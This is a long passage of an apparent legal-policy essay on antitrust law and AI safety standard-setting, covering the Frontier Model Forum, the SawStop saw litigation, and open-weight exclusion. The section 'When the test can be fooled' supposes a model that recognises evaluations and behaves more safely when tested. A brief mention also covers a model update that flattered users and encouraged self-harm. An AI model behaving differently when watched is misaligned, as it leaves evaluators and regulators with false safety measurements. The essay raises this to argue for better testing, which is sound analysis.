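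*Silver* therefore offers little protection to the FINRA-style standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan. No statute requires AI developers to regulate themselves, so fair hearings would not exempt the body from antitrust law. If Congress gave the body that task, *Silver* would become important again, and the body would probably have to give a developer notice, reasons and a hearing before excluding it.

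A safety body should offer hearings anyway. The 2004 standards statute protects only bodies that provide due process, and a reason recorded at the time is harder to dismiss as a pretext. The minutes of Northwest's directors did not make clear why the members had expelled Pacific.

### What members of the Frontier Model Forum get

To apply *Northwest* to an AI safety body, a court would need to know what only members can get, whether outsiders can find it elsewhere, and whether the entry criteria serve the body's purpose. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious body to examine. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same six that Schnabel and Crane named in mid-2026. The six companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. If the board refuses an applicant, a court could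 therefore easily find an agreement among competitors.

Membership brings several possible advantages:

- Threat reports are the most exclusive benefit. Members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. Outsiders can read the Forum's public papers but not this material.
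- Some test sets are available more widely. The Forum's AI Safety Fund supported a test of whether models can help with practical virology work. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use its 322 questions, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). But members have also used their private exchanges to build test data on cyber and biological risks, which the Forum had not released by February.
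- Members see drafts first. Their security experts developed a system for rating cyber jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easy they are to discover and use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the common scoring system for software flaws. Outsiders could comment only on the finished first version.
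- Members control the board, so they also have the votes that matter most.
- The Forum gives its members a collective voice with officials. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* includes testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 and comments on NIST's outline for a testing standard. Outsiders can answer the same public requests for comment, but a small company may find it harder to get an invitation to testify.

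None of this yet looks as important to an AI developer as news was to a newspaper. A developer can pay specialists to look for jailbreaks in its model, and can join other groups. The Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members when it proposed its own guidelines in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Outsiders can get guidance there, though not necessarily the leading laboratories' threat reports. The Forum's members also agree to use shared information only for safety and security, which limits its commercial value.

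The threat reports could become essential if buyers began to rely on them. Suppose insurers test every model against 500 jailbreaks, most of them from the Forum's private collection. Members block 490 because they have studied them, while an equally careful outsider blocks 350. The outsider then pays more for insurance or cannot get it, and it cannot reliably discover through its own research which techniques it has missed. It would have a good argument that the Forum controls something it needs to compete.

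A plaintiff might instead try to show that the six members together have market power. That would meet the threshold in *Northwest* but not necessarily make a refusal unlawful per se, because the Forum could plausibly argue that confidential sharing helps its members sell safer models. A court would more likely apply the rule of reason, and the entry criteria would then matter a great deal.

### Three refused applicants

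Under the Forum's published criteria, an applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, disclose how it evaluates and reduces them, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a model's deployment. It must also support safety research, including evaluations by third parties, and must take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

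For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company can therefore qualify even if it is months behind the leaders.

A small start-up that makes a modest model for summarising contracts would fail the capability test. The Forum could easily defend refusing it, because it has little to report about models that might help someone build a weapon. But a start-up that trains a model good enough to meet the 12-month definition has the same risks to manage as the members, and the membership fee might keep it out. The Forum had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. If six equal fees had supplied all of it, each member would have paid $500,000, or $1.5 million over three years. A flat fee of that size would be hard to justify for a company with 40 employees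 when the Forum could charge according to revenue.

**A developer that releases open weights.** Schnabel and Crane report an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that in mid-2026 open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so the best open-weight models could meet the 12-month definition. The developer could also meet the safety criterion by delaying a release, although it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The Forum could reasonably ask how the developer would act on a warning, since the developer cannot monitor or block requests to copies that others run. But the Forum would struggle to defend a refusal based only on open weights, because its criteria do not mention them and Meta was already releasing open-weight models when it joined in 2024.

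**A Chinese laboratory.** The criteria do not mention nationality either, and the strongest Chinese laboratories are probably close enough to the frontier to qualify. But the Forum would have its best reason for refusing one of them. Its members want to stop Chinese laboratories from copying their models through distillation, and a White House official has said that one, Moonshot AI, distilled an Anthropic model. A member cannot safely report an attack to a group that includes the suspected attacker. Because Chinese laboratories also compete with the Forum's members, a plaintiff would call an unexplained refusal a pretext, so the Forum should rely on evidence about the particular applicant or on a published security rule. If US law prohibited the exchange of information, the government's decision would cause the applicant's loss.

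These concerns are much weaker for work that involves no secrets. The Agentic AI Foundation, which develops open standards for AI agents, had 305 members in October 2026, and the newest included China's Ant Group (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

Schnabel and Crane note that SpaceX's AI division and all start-ups are outside the Forum, but they do not say that any of these companies applied. Their absence therefore does not prove that the Forum has refused anyone.

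### The case for a small membership

The Frontier Model Forum has serious reasons to stay small. Its May 2026 paper, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that sharing depends on trust. A company will share less if it fears that disclosure will help its competitors or expose it to a regulator or a lawsuit. This fear grows with each company that joins, and a laboratory that finds a serious flaw in its own model can choose to tell nobody.

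Secrecy matters even more for jailbreaks, because an attacker who obtains a working jailbreak can use it. A leak from one careless member could harm the users of every model on which the technique works. The Forum therefore has good reason to check an applicant's security before granting access, and to exclude a company that cannot protect the material.

The Forum also limits its exchanges to the most serious risks, so that participants are working on the same technical problems. A company whose models cannot help with a cyberattack would learn about dangers its models do not pose and could offer little in return. If the Forum had to admit such a company, the leading laboratories might move their useful discussions to private meetings, with fewer rules and no written limits on how anyone used the information.

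These arguments would carry weight under the rule of reason, but excluding other developers can also make AI less safe. If six companies fix a flaw and don't tell a seventh, attackers can switch to the seventh company's model. The case for secrecy also does not justify letting the same six companies control a standard that everyone else must meet. In testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, distinguished between the safety practices the Forum publishes and its private information channel. In practice they overlap, because the Forum has used the private exchanges to develop guidance on how models should respond to risky requests.

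### Access without a vote

Northwest sold to outsiders at members' prices and withheld only the rebate. A safety body can likewise share much of its information with outsiders without giving them seats on its board. The Forum plans to try sharing its threat reports this way, starting with other frontier AI companies. Outsiders could accept the same confidentiality rules and limits on use as members, and pay a fee that covers the cost of serving them.

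Some outsiders will not qualify for the full reports, but the body could still warn them when a jailbreak works on their models, without sharing the rest of its collection. If test questions must stay secret, an independent laboratory could run the test on any developer's model and return the score with a general description of the failures. In a March 2025 paper, the Forum proposed sorting biological safety test results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that should stay private. A body could use the same approach for other risks, as long as non-members can also qualify as trusted.

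The terms must be good enough to be useful. If outsiders learn of a new attack a month after members do, the delay alone could put them at the kind of severe disadvantage that concerned Brennan. The bill that Schnabel and Crane support would make wider sharing easier, because its antitrust protection would cover small developers as well as the Forum's members.

Outsiders also need a say in drafts that may become standards. The Forum is taking public comments on its jailbreak ratings until 21 December 2026 and will review them "in consultation with our members", according to Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The Forum should publish the comments and explain why it rejected any of them. That may be enough while the ratings only help security teams decide what to fix first. If insurers or government buyers start to require a particular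 rating, the Forum should hand the system to an open and balanced standards committee where affected companies can vote.

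## The SawStop case: design rules, performance rules and rejected safety technology

A standards committee can also harm a company by declining to require its invention. In *SD3 v. Black & Decker* (2015), the inventor of a saw that stops when it touches skin accused the leading saw makers of agreeing not to license the technology and of steering the industry's safety standard towards blade guards. An appeals court revived the licensing claim but rejected the claims about the standard. A federal agency spent 22 years considering whether to require such technology, then dropped the idea.

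### The saw that nobody licensed

The user of a table saw pushes wood by hand into a spinning blade that sticks up through the table. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a system that detects when skin touches the blade and stops the blade so quickly that the user should get only a small cut. His company, SawStop, showed manufacturers a prototype in August 2000 and asked for a royalty of about 8 percent of the wholesale price.

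The Fourth Circuit's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015) describes what allegedly happened next. Several manufacturers were impressed, but they worried that if one major company sold saws with the technology, people injured by other companies' saws could sue and argue that those saws were defective. In October 2001 the saw makers held a separate meeting during the annual meeting of their trade association, the Power Tool Institute. According to SawStop, they decided that either all of them would adopt the technology or none would, and then chose none. Within months the licensing talks collapsed. Ryobi stopped replying after SawStop asked it to correct a minor ambiguity in a draft licence. Black & Decker offered a 1 percent royalty, but only if SawStop took on various legal risks.

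SawStop then turned to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private standards body. In December 2002 Gass proposed that UL require the technology on every table saw, but the responsible panel rejected the idea. SawStop alleged that the panel consisted of the manufacturers' employees and friendly consultants, who had agreed to vote as a bloc. In 2007 UL adopted a requirement that blade guards have one barrier on top and one on each side. SawStop claimed that the manufacturers had also conspired to obtain this change.

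SawStop began making its own saws in 2004, but they remained a very small part of the market. In 2014 it sued nearly two dozen companies for $200 million before trebling, according to Reinhart, a law firm that defended some of them.

### Inferring an agreement from parallel conduct

Competitors rarely write down an unlawful agreement, so plaintiffs often point out that the companies behaved alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to keep out new competitors and stay out of one another's territory. The Supreme Court held that the case could not go ahead on parallel conduct alone, because each company might have had its own reasons. A complaint must also contain facts that make an agreement plausible, which lawyers call "plus factors".

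The trial judge dismissed SawStop's whole complaint, but the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, revived the boycott claim against some of the manufacturers by two votes to one. Judge Agee found parallel conduct in the fact that none of them had adopted the technology. He also found several plus factors:

- SawStop had described a particular meeting, named at least six people who took part, and alleged that they voted.
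- The manufacturers had a common motive, which was to avoid liability for their existing saws.
- They allegedly controlled 85 percent of the market, which would make an agreement easier to reach.
- They had allegedly agreed not to "leave a paper trail".

Agee stressed that an agreement only had to be plausible at this stage, not probable, since SawStop had not yet seen the manufacturers' files.

Judge Wilkinson dissented. He thought the manufacturers had not even behaved alike, because three of them kept negotiating after the October meeting and some offered licences. Agee had suggested that companies might give different excuses to hide a boycott, but Wilkinson objected that they would then look guilty whether they acted alike or differently. He also thought each company had good reasons to refuse on its own, since the technology was expensive and unproven. He feared that companies would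 settle weak cases to avoid the cost of handing over documents, which was one of the Supreme Court's concerns in *Twombly*.

Wilkinson was right that a failure to buy an expensive new device proves little. But SawStop also described a meeting at which competitors made a joint decision, and this was enough to justify looking at the evidence.

The suit still failed in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018), where the same three Fourth Circuit judges unanimously held that SawStop had sued too late. Antitrust plaintiffs normally have four years from the injury to sue, and the talks had ended by June 2002. SawStop argued that it learned of the vote only in 2010, when a former Ryobi engineer testified in an injury case. But Gass had told a newspaper in 2004 that saw makers were colluding, and a law firm had warned SawStop about the time limit in 2006. The judges found that SawStop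 knew enough by 2003.

So no court decided whether there had been a boycott, and the evidence that emerged was ambiguous. According to the 2018 opinion, the trade association's members voted in 2001 to pool their test data and jointly develop a rival finger-sensing technology. In 2003 the Department of Justice published a notice of their project under the same research law that MLCommons now uses.

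An AI company that suspects a boycott faces the same difficulty. If it sues on suspicion alone, a judge may dismiss the case under *Twombly*, but if it waits for a witness to come forward, it may run out of time to sue. It should keep a record of who broke off negotiations, when, and what reasons they gave.

### Why the claims about the standard failed

In 2015, all three judges rejected the claims about UL. SawStop had shown only that manufacturers' representatives sat on the panel and voted against its proposal, which they were entitled to do. It had not alleged anything like the hired voters in *Allied Tube*. Agee wrote that courts should not become appeal boards for standards committees, even if UL had made the wrong technical choice.

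UL also had not excluded SawStop, because SawStop could still sell its saws with UL's mark. SawStop wanted UL to impose its technology on everyone else, and Agee found it much harder to see how a "refusal to impose" harms competition. Any extra costs from the new guards fell on every manufacturer that wanted to comply.

This is sensible antitrust law, but it does little for safety. The requirement for the new guards took effect in January 2010. *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*, a 2023 proposal from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), estimates that emergency departments treated about 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. Many users take the guard off to see the cut better. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* replies that saws with the old guards stay in use for decades, so the totals don't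 show the improvement. A CPSC study of 2017 injuries suggested that the new guards might be safer. UL held ballots in 2015 and 2016 on requiring technology that limits the injury when a hand touches the blade. Both proposals failed, although CPSC staff supported them.

Companies that could face lawsuits if a safer design became normal have a reason to keep it out of a standard, and antitrust law will usually let them vote against it. Suppose a start-up invents a monitor that catches far more attempts to use AI models for hacking than the leading developers' own systems do. The developers fear that if one of them buys it, courts will treat the others' safeguards as inadequate. The start-up has a boycott claim if they agree that none will buy the monitor, but it probably has no claim if each independently votes against requiring it, even though the standard then endorses weaker protection.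 This is another reason to give votes to users and independent experts.

### A test with an artificial finger

Gass and his colleagues had also petitioned the CPSC in April 2003. The agency began a formal rulemaking in 2011 and published proposals in 2017 and 2023. Under the 2023 proposal, a tester would move a probe that stands in for a finger towards the spinning blade at one metre per second. The saw would pass if the blade cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into the probe.

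That limit came from medical evidence. UL had found that cuts up to 4 millimetres deep are usually simple to treat, while deeper ones can need much more care. CPSC staff subtracted half a millimetre because the probe represents the flesh beneath the outer layer of skin. In their tests, SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe, and a Bosch saw cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres.

The CPSC's proposal was a performance requirement, a rule that sets the result a product must achieve but not the means of achieving it. Gass's system jams a brake into the blade, Bosch's used a small explosive charge to pull the blade down, and the Austrian company Felder used electromagnets. UL's rule on guards, by contrast, was largely a design requirement, because it specified how manufacturers had to build the product.

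The Power Tool Institute objected that SawStop's patents would make the CPSC's rule a design requirement in practice. In 2017 SawStop obtained an order that kept Bosch's saw out of the United States, and in May 2024 it sued Felder. In a letter to SawStop, a CPSC commissioner noted that Gass held more than 100 patents on the technology by 2016, and that the agency's record contained no commitment to license them to competitors on fair terms. SawStop later offered to open one patent to the public if the rule took effect.

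The two sides also disagreed about whether the rule's benefits would exceed its costs. The CPSC expected the rule to prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. But the cheapest saws would more than double in price, to at least $400. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC seeks comments on its proposed safety standard addressing blade contact injuries* (2023), the CPSC put the cost of redesigning each model at $100,000 to $700,000, which would burden small manufacturers most. The Power Tool Institute cited a review that predicted a net loss of $388 million a year.

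Lawmakers from both parties had objected that one company owned the technology (Carrier Management, 2025). On 20 August 2025, under new leadership, the CPSC announced it was dropping the rule. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) groups the rule with proposals that the agency says do not advance safety. Ferguson (2025), the FTC's chairman, supported the withdrawal in a letter giving his personal views and accused the patent holder of "using rulemaking to eliminate competition". The National Consumers League replied that the rule was technology neutral (Adams, *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*).

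The withdrawal became formal on 29 September 2025. According to the Federal Register (2025), the CPSC would have to publish a new proposal to regulate in this area again.

The rule's text was neutral, but SawStop had taken legal action against Bosch and Felder, the makers of two rival systems that the agency named. The CPSC could have answered much of this criticism by making the rule conditional on a binding promise from SawStop to license its patents on fair terms. An AI standards body should likewise ask its members about patents before it adopts a performance limit that only one company's safeguard can meet.

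### Why regulators prefer performance requirements

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to regulate products by performance rather than design where appropriate. The CPSC's statute authorises it to set requirements for performance or labelling, and the agency must consider how to achieve its aim with the least harm to competition.

There are several practical reasons for this preference. A performance requirement lets a company keep selling an unusual product if it is safe. It rewards anyone who finds a cheaper or better way to reach the same result, whereas a design requirement gives engineers little reason to look for one. It also addresses the harm directly. A saw sold with a perfect guard meets a design requirement, even if the owner later removes the guard and loses its protection.

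Performance requirements also make it harder for a committee to favour its members. A manufacturer can easily write a standard that describes its own product, but has more trouble explaining why a safe product should fail because it works differently.

### Two rules for AI models

Suppose a committee wants to stop people from using AI models to plan cyberattacks. It could adopt a design rule requiring every developer to use an input classifier, a program that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. The rule would also require developers to offer the model only through a hosted interface, so that it runs on computers they control. Alternatively, the committee could adopt a performance rule allowing no more than 1 percent of attempts in a defined set of misuse tests to succeed.

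Five hypothetical developers would fare very differently:

| Developer's safeguard and release method | Misuse attempts that succeed | Design requirement | Performance requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good input classifier, hosted | 0.4% | Passes | Passes |
| Poor input classifier, hosted | 5% | Passes | Fails |
| Monitor that checks answers instead of requests, hosted | 0.6% | Fails | Passes |
| Dangerous material removed from the training data, customers run the model themselves | 0.8% | Fails | Passes |
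| Model trained to refuse, open weights | 0.7% as released | Fails | Depends on whether testers may modify the model |

The least safe of the five meets the design requirement, while three safer ones fail it. The developer that checks answers could add an input classifier, at some cost. The developer whose customers run the model themselves would have to change its business, and could lose hospital customers that do not let patient records leave their own computers. The open-weight developer could comply only by ending the open release of its weights.

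Under the rule of reason, a developer excluded by the design requirement could argue that the performance requirement is a less restrictive way to get the same benefit. This argument would be especially strong if every committee member already used a classifier and a hosted interface. To rebut it, the members would need evidence that the other safeguards fail in ways the misuse tests do not detect.

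### When the test can be fooled

A performance requirement is only as good as its test, and even the table-saw test caused disputes. Bosch pointed out that the wording of the 2017 proposal would let a manufacturer move the probe towards the blade at an angle, which would probably make the cut shallower, and the CPSC changed it. Bosch also warned that a grounded metal probe might trigger the safety system more easily than a person would. The agency answered that its test used a circuit that imitates the human body, so the probe's material made little difference.

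A further problem with AI tests is that current models can show signs of detecting that they are being evaluated. Suppose a model helps with 6 percent of misuse attempts in ordinary use, but with only 0.5 percent when it detects a test. If it detects 95 percent of tests, its measured rate is about 0.8 percent. It meets the 1 percent limit, although its rate in ordinary use is six times that limit. A competitor's model that helps with 1.2 percent of attempts, whether or not it is being tested, fails.

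Such a test harms competition as well as safety, because it shuts out the safer product. The committee could reduce this problem by having an independent tester write new questions that resemble ordinary requests, and by checking the results against misuse that developers and customers find after release. It should also decide in advance what happens when a model shows signs of recognising the test. For instance, the tester might have to repeat the test in a more realistic form before passing the model.

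If no available test is reliable enough, a design requirement may be the better choice for a time, because an inspector can at least confirm that a classifier is running. The committee should then accept any other safeguard that a developer can show is equally effective, and set a date to review the requirement.

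## A worked case: a safety standard that open-weight developers cannot meet

A standard can exclude open-weight models without mentioning them. The case below, including the companies and their accounts, is hypothetical, but it uses real data on how open-weight models perform and what happens after their release.

Five leading developers sell only closed models, which means they never publish the weights (the trained parameters). Together they make 80 percent of sales of AI models to large American businesses. They adopt a common safety standard for frontier models, under which a developer must:

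- keep the model's weights secret
- monitor how people use the model after release
- be able to withdraw the model if it proves dangerous
- pay for an outside audit every year.

Ten smaller developers make the other 20 percent of sales, and six of them publish their weights. The five leaders do not agree to shut anyone out, but insurers and corporate buyers soon treat the standard as a minimum. Smaller developers that do not comply lose customers, which is the kind of loss Indian Head recovered for in *Allied Tube*.

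### What money can fix and what it cannot

By definition, an open-weight developer cannot meet the first clause, because it can monitor only the copies on its own servers and cannot recall the others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

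The audit clause only costs money. Published weights may even help an auditor, because anyone can check the developer's claims against the model itself.

| Clause | Small closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weights | Can comply by paying for security | Cannot comply |
| Monitoring after release | Can comply, at a cost that grows with use | Can monitor only its own servers |
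| Power to withdraw | Can comply cheaply | Can withdraw only the copies it hosts |
| Annual audit | Can comply, at a fixed cost | Can comply, at a fixed cost |

Even without the secrecy clause, the monitoring and withdrawal clauses would exclude the six open-weight developers. They could comply only by giving up open release, and customers that run the models on their own computers would then need another supplier.

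### The arithmetic of raising rivals' costs

Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed a two-step test for claims that a firm has harmed competition by raising its rivals' costs. A court should first ask whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs. If it does, the court should ask whether this lets the firm charge more than the competitive price. Krattenmaker and Salop expected few claims to pass both steps.

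They were writing about contracts between buyers and suppliers. In one example, the aluminium maker Alcoa got some electric utilities to promise not to supply power to other aluminium makers, apparently without buying any power itself. But the economics also applies to standards. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to a dominant firm.

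Suppose every developer in the example charges $10 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and spends $6 of that on computing. The other $4 goes towards fixed costs. The annual audit costs each developer $12 million, including the staff and record-keeping it requires.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales, in units of a million tokens | 100 million | 12.5 million |
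| Audit cost per unit | $0.12 | $0.96 |
| Extra units needed to break even | 3 million | 3 million |
| Extra units as a share of sales | 3% | 24% |

A developer's break-even volume is its fixed costs divided by the $4 it keeps on each unit. If a small developer had fixed costs of $40 million before the standard, it needed to sell 10 million units to break even, and its actual sales gave it a profit of $10 million. The audit raises its break-even volume to 13 million units, which is more than it sells now, so it loses $2 million a year.

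The audit is a fixed cost, so it does not necessarily raise prices. As Krattenmaker and Salop explain, short-run prices depend on what it costs to supply a little more, which a fixed cost does not change. The audit gives the large developers power over price only if it makes some small developers leave the market or give up plans to expand.

Monitoring costs affect prices sooner because they grow with use. Suppose monitoring adds 50 cents per unit for a small closed developer but only 10 cents for a large one that has already built the software, and the market price rises by 30 cents. A large developer pays 22 cents more per unit, including the audit, and receives 30 cents more, so it gains 8 cents per unit, or $8 million a year. This fits Salop and Scheffman's result that the strategy is profitable if the price the large firm can get for its original output rises by more than its average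 cost. If the price rose by only 20 cents, each large developer would lose $2 million a year on its existing sales and would need to sell about half a million more units to make up for it.

With the 30-cent increase, customers of the five pay $150 million more a year. Of that, $110 million covers the audits and monitoring, which may be worth the money if they prevent serious harm. The other $40 million is extra profit.

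Even if competition among the five keeps the price at $10, they have a motive to exclude open-weight models. If the six open-weight developers leave the market and the five divide their customers equally, each gains 15 million units, which bring in $60 million towards fixed costs. That is more than the $23.5 million each would spend on audits and monitoring.

### The excluded developers' case

The six open-weight developers sue. If the five had agreed to keep non-compliant models off their cloud platforms, the six would ask the court to apply the per se rule, as in *Radiant Burners*. Without such an agreement, the court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the six would have to prove harm to competition in a particular market.

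The five might argue that open-weight models belong to a separate, less capable market. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

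Prices also suggest that the two kinds of model compete. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The five companies could answer that open models are further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers could not have seen. The companies could add that many American banks would not use a Chinese model at any price, which makes Ergo's six-month lag the more relevant figure. The best evidence would come from the companies' own files, such as an email proposing a price cut in response to a new open-weight release.

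With 80 percent of sales, the five probably have market power if new competitors cannot easily enter. Krattenmaker and Salop suggest comparing the market's concentration before the exclusion with its concentration among the firms that remain. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. If the five are equal in size, and the other ten are too, the index starts at 1,320. It rises to about 1,670 if the six open-weight developers leave, and to 2,000 if the cost of audits also drives out the four small closed ones. Under the federal agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Krattenmaker and Salop warn against copying merger thresholds exactly, and they would also ask whether the remaining firms still compete hard with one another. If those firms do, the price may not rise, and the six could lose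 their whole business and still be unable to prove that customers pay more.

The six would then rely on harm to choice and innovation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists benefits that customers would lose. Companies can build products on an open-weight model without paying to train their own, and can adapt it to languages and specialised tasks that closed developers neglect. Some safety research also needs direct access to a model's parameters. To win, the six would need customers to testify that no closed model was an adequate substitute.

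Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, has warned the agencies about this kind of harm in general terms. Its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment*, submitted on 30 April 2026, opposed any guidance that would let large firms entrench themselves by "abusing standard-setting processes". It argued that compliance burdens fall most heavily on small companies, which may abandon useful joint projects because they cannot afford legal advice. It also asked for safe harbours covering AI benchmarks, open technical standards and the exchange of security information. Under its proposal, firms with market power in highly concentrated industries would not qualify and would remain subject to the ordinary rule of reason.

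Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in this argument, and it cites only its own earlier essays for the warning about standard setting. Its point about size holds for fixed costs, as the audit example shows, but not for every standard. The firm itself says that common evaluation methods can reduce costs for small developers, who cannot afford to design their own.

### The safety defence

The five would point to evidence that publishing weights is irreversible and that safeguards do not reliably survive it. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can undo any model's safeguards, and people have already made thousands of open-weight language models with safeguards disabled. Researchers have developed training methods to resist this, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that others have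 reversed such methods with fewer than 100 training examples. Many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges, so the main concern is determined attackers.

Recent evidence also indicates what such attackers could do. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, they publish the fix before users receive it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

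People disagree about how much harm follows. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) points out that an attacker with a working exploit still needs to get victims to a malicious website. He had earlier argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that it announced in April. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October, he still largely held that view but said he was nervous about it.

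The lag between open and closed models also matters for the defence. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 performs about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, though they caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. A shorter lag makes open-weight models closer substitutes for closed ones, which helps the six prove harm to competition. It also puts dangerous skills in public hands sooner, which helps the five justify the standard. The five can argue without contradiction that open-weight models are weak competitors but still dangerous, because a model's commercial success depends on how it compares with its rivals, while an attacker only needs it to be good enough to break into a network.

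Even so, the defence has several weaknesses. A court may give little or no weight to benefits for people who are not the developers' customers. The five can argue that their own customers benefit, because a developer that hosts its model can correct a flaw for all of them at once, while Tse and colleagues note that a fix for an open-weight model works only where users choose to install it. But some customers want their own copy of a model precisely so that no supplier can change or withdraw it.

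The five must also justify the clauses that exclude open-weight models, not just the standard as a whole. Krattenmaker and Salop argued that a court judging an exclusionary contract should ignore any savings the parties could have had without the exclusionary term. The benefits of audits and better testing therefore do not justify a secrecy rule for models too weak to help an attacker.

The standard would also do little about the most capable open-weight models. Chinese developers that sell mainly outside the United States could keep publishing weights for attackers to download. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one. The standard might therefore remove American competitors from the market while leaving attackers with access to better Chinese models. The five could reply that this would change if an American developer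 took the lead.

The largest American companies do not all share the interests of the five companies in this example, since Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026.

### Less restrictive ways to manage the risk

If the five show a benefit to competition, the six could point to three less restrictive measures developers can take before publishing weights.

A developer can weaken a dangerous skill in its model. Moonshot AI says it measured and deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

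A developer can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) presents such filtering as a safeguard that resists tampering. Its method used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked well for knowledge related to biological weapons, but that another team's filter had no effect on gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

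Finally, a developer can offer the model through its own servers and watch for misuse before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro for only about twelve days.

None of these measures lets a developer recall a model. The six would therefore struggle to prove that the alternatives work as well as secrecy for the most dangerous models. They have a much better argument for models with modest hacking capabilities. If the six can prove harm to customers, a court would probably uphold the audit clause and reject the blanket ban on published weights.

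### Redrafting the standard

The five could keep most of the safety benefit with narrower clauses.

| Original clause | Redraft |
|---|---|
| Keep all weights secret | Keep weights secret if the model passes a set level of dangerous capability |
| Monitor all use after release | Monitor hosted copies, and look for dangerous modified versions that others publish |
| Be able to withdraw every model | Be able to withdraw hosted models, and run a hosted trial before publishing weights |
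| Pay the full cost of an annual audit | Have the same audit, but pay in proportion to revenue |

The last and simplest change is to split audit costs in proportion to revenue. Auditing all fifteen developers costs $180 million a year, or 2.88 percent of their combined revenue of $6.25 billion. If each paid that percentage of its own revenue, a small developer's bill would fall from $12 million to $3.6 million. The small developer would break even at 10.9 million units and stay profitable. A large developer would pay $28.8 million, or about 29 cents per unit.

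Exempting small developers altogether would be cheaper for them but less safe, because a small company can also release a dangerous model. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) makes the related point that a voluntary safety code is only as good as its weakest link. Duties that depend on a model's measured capability avoid this problem because they apply to any company whose model is dangerous enough.

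Suppose an independent tester removes a model's safeguards, as an attacker would, and gives it 100 hacking tasks. The standard could then set these rules for open-weight releases:

- If the model completes fewer than 20 tasks, the developer may publish the weights.
- If it completes 20 to 50, the developer must first show that its safeguards resist a set amount of tampering, and must offer the model only through its own servers for 90 days.
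- If it completes more than 50, the developer must keep the weights secret and comply with the original monitoring and withdrawal clauses.

A closed model that completes 30 tasks could go on sale at once with monitoring, while an open-weight one would have to wait. This difference is defensible because the closed developer can still act after release. Tse and colleagues accept that the triggers for open-weight models should be more cautious for this reason. Their concession is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its own models, helped write the framework.

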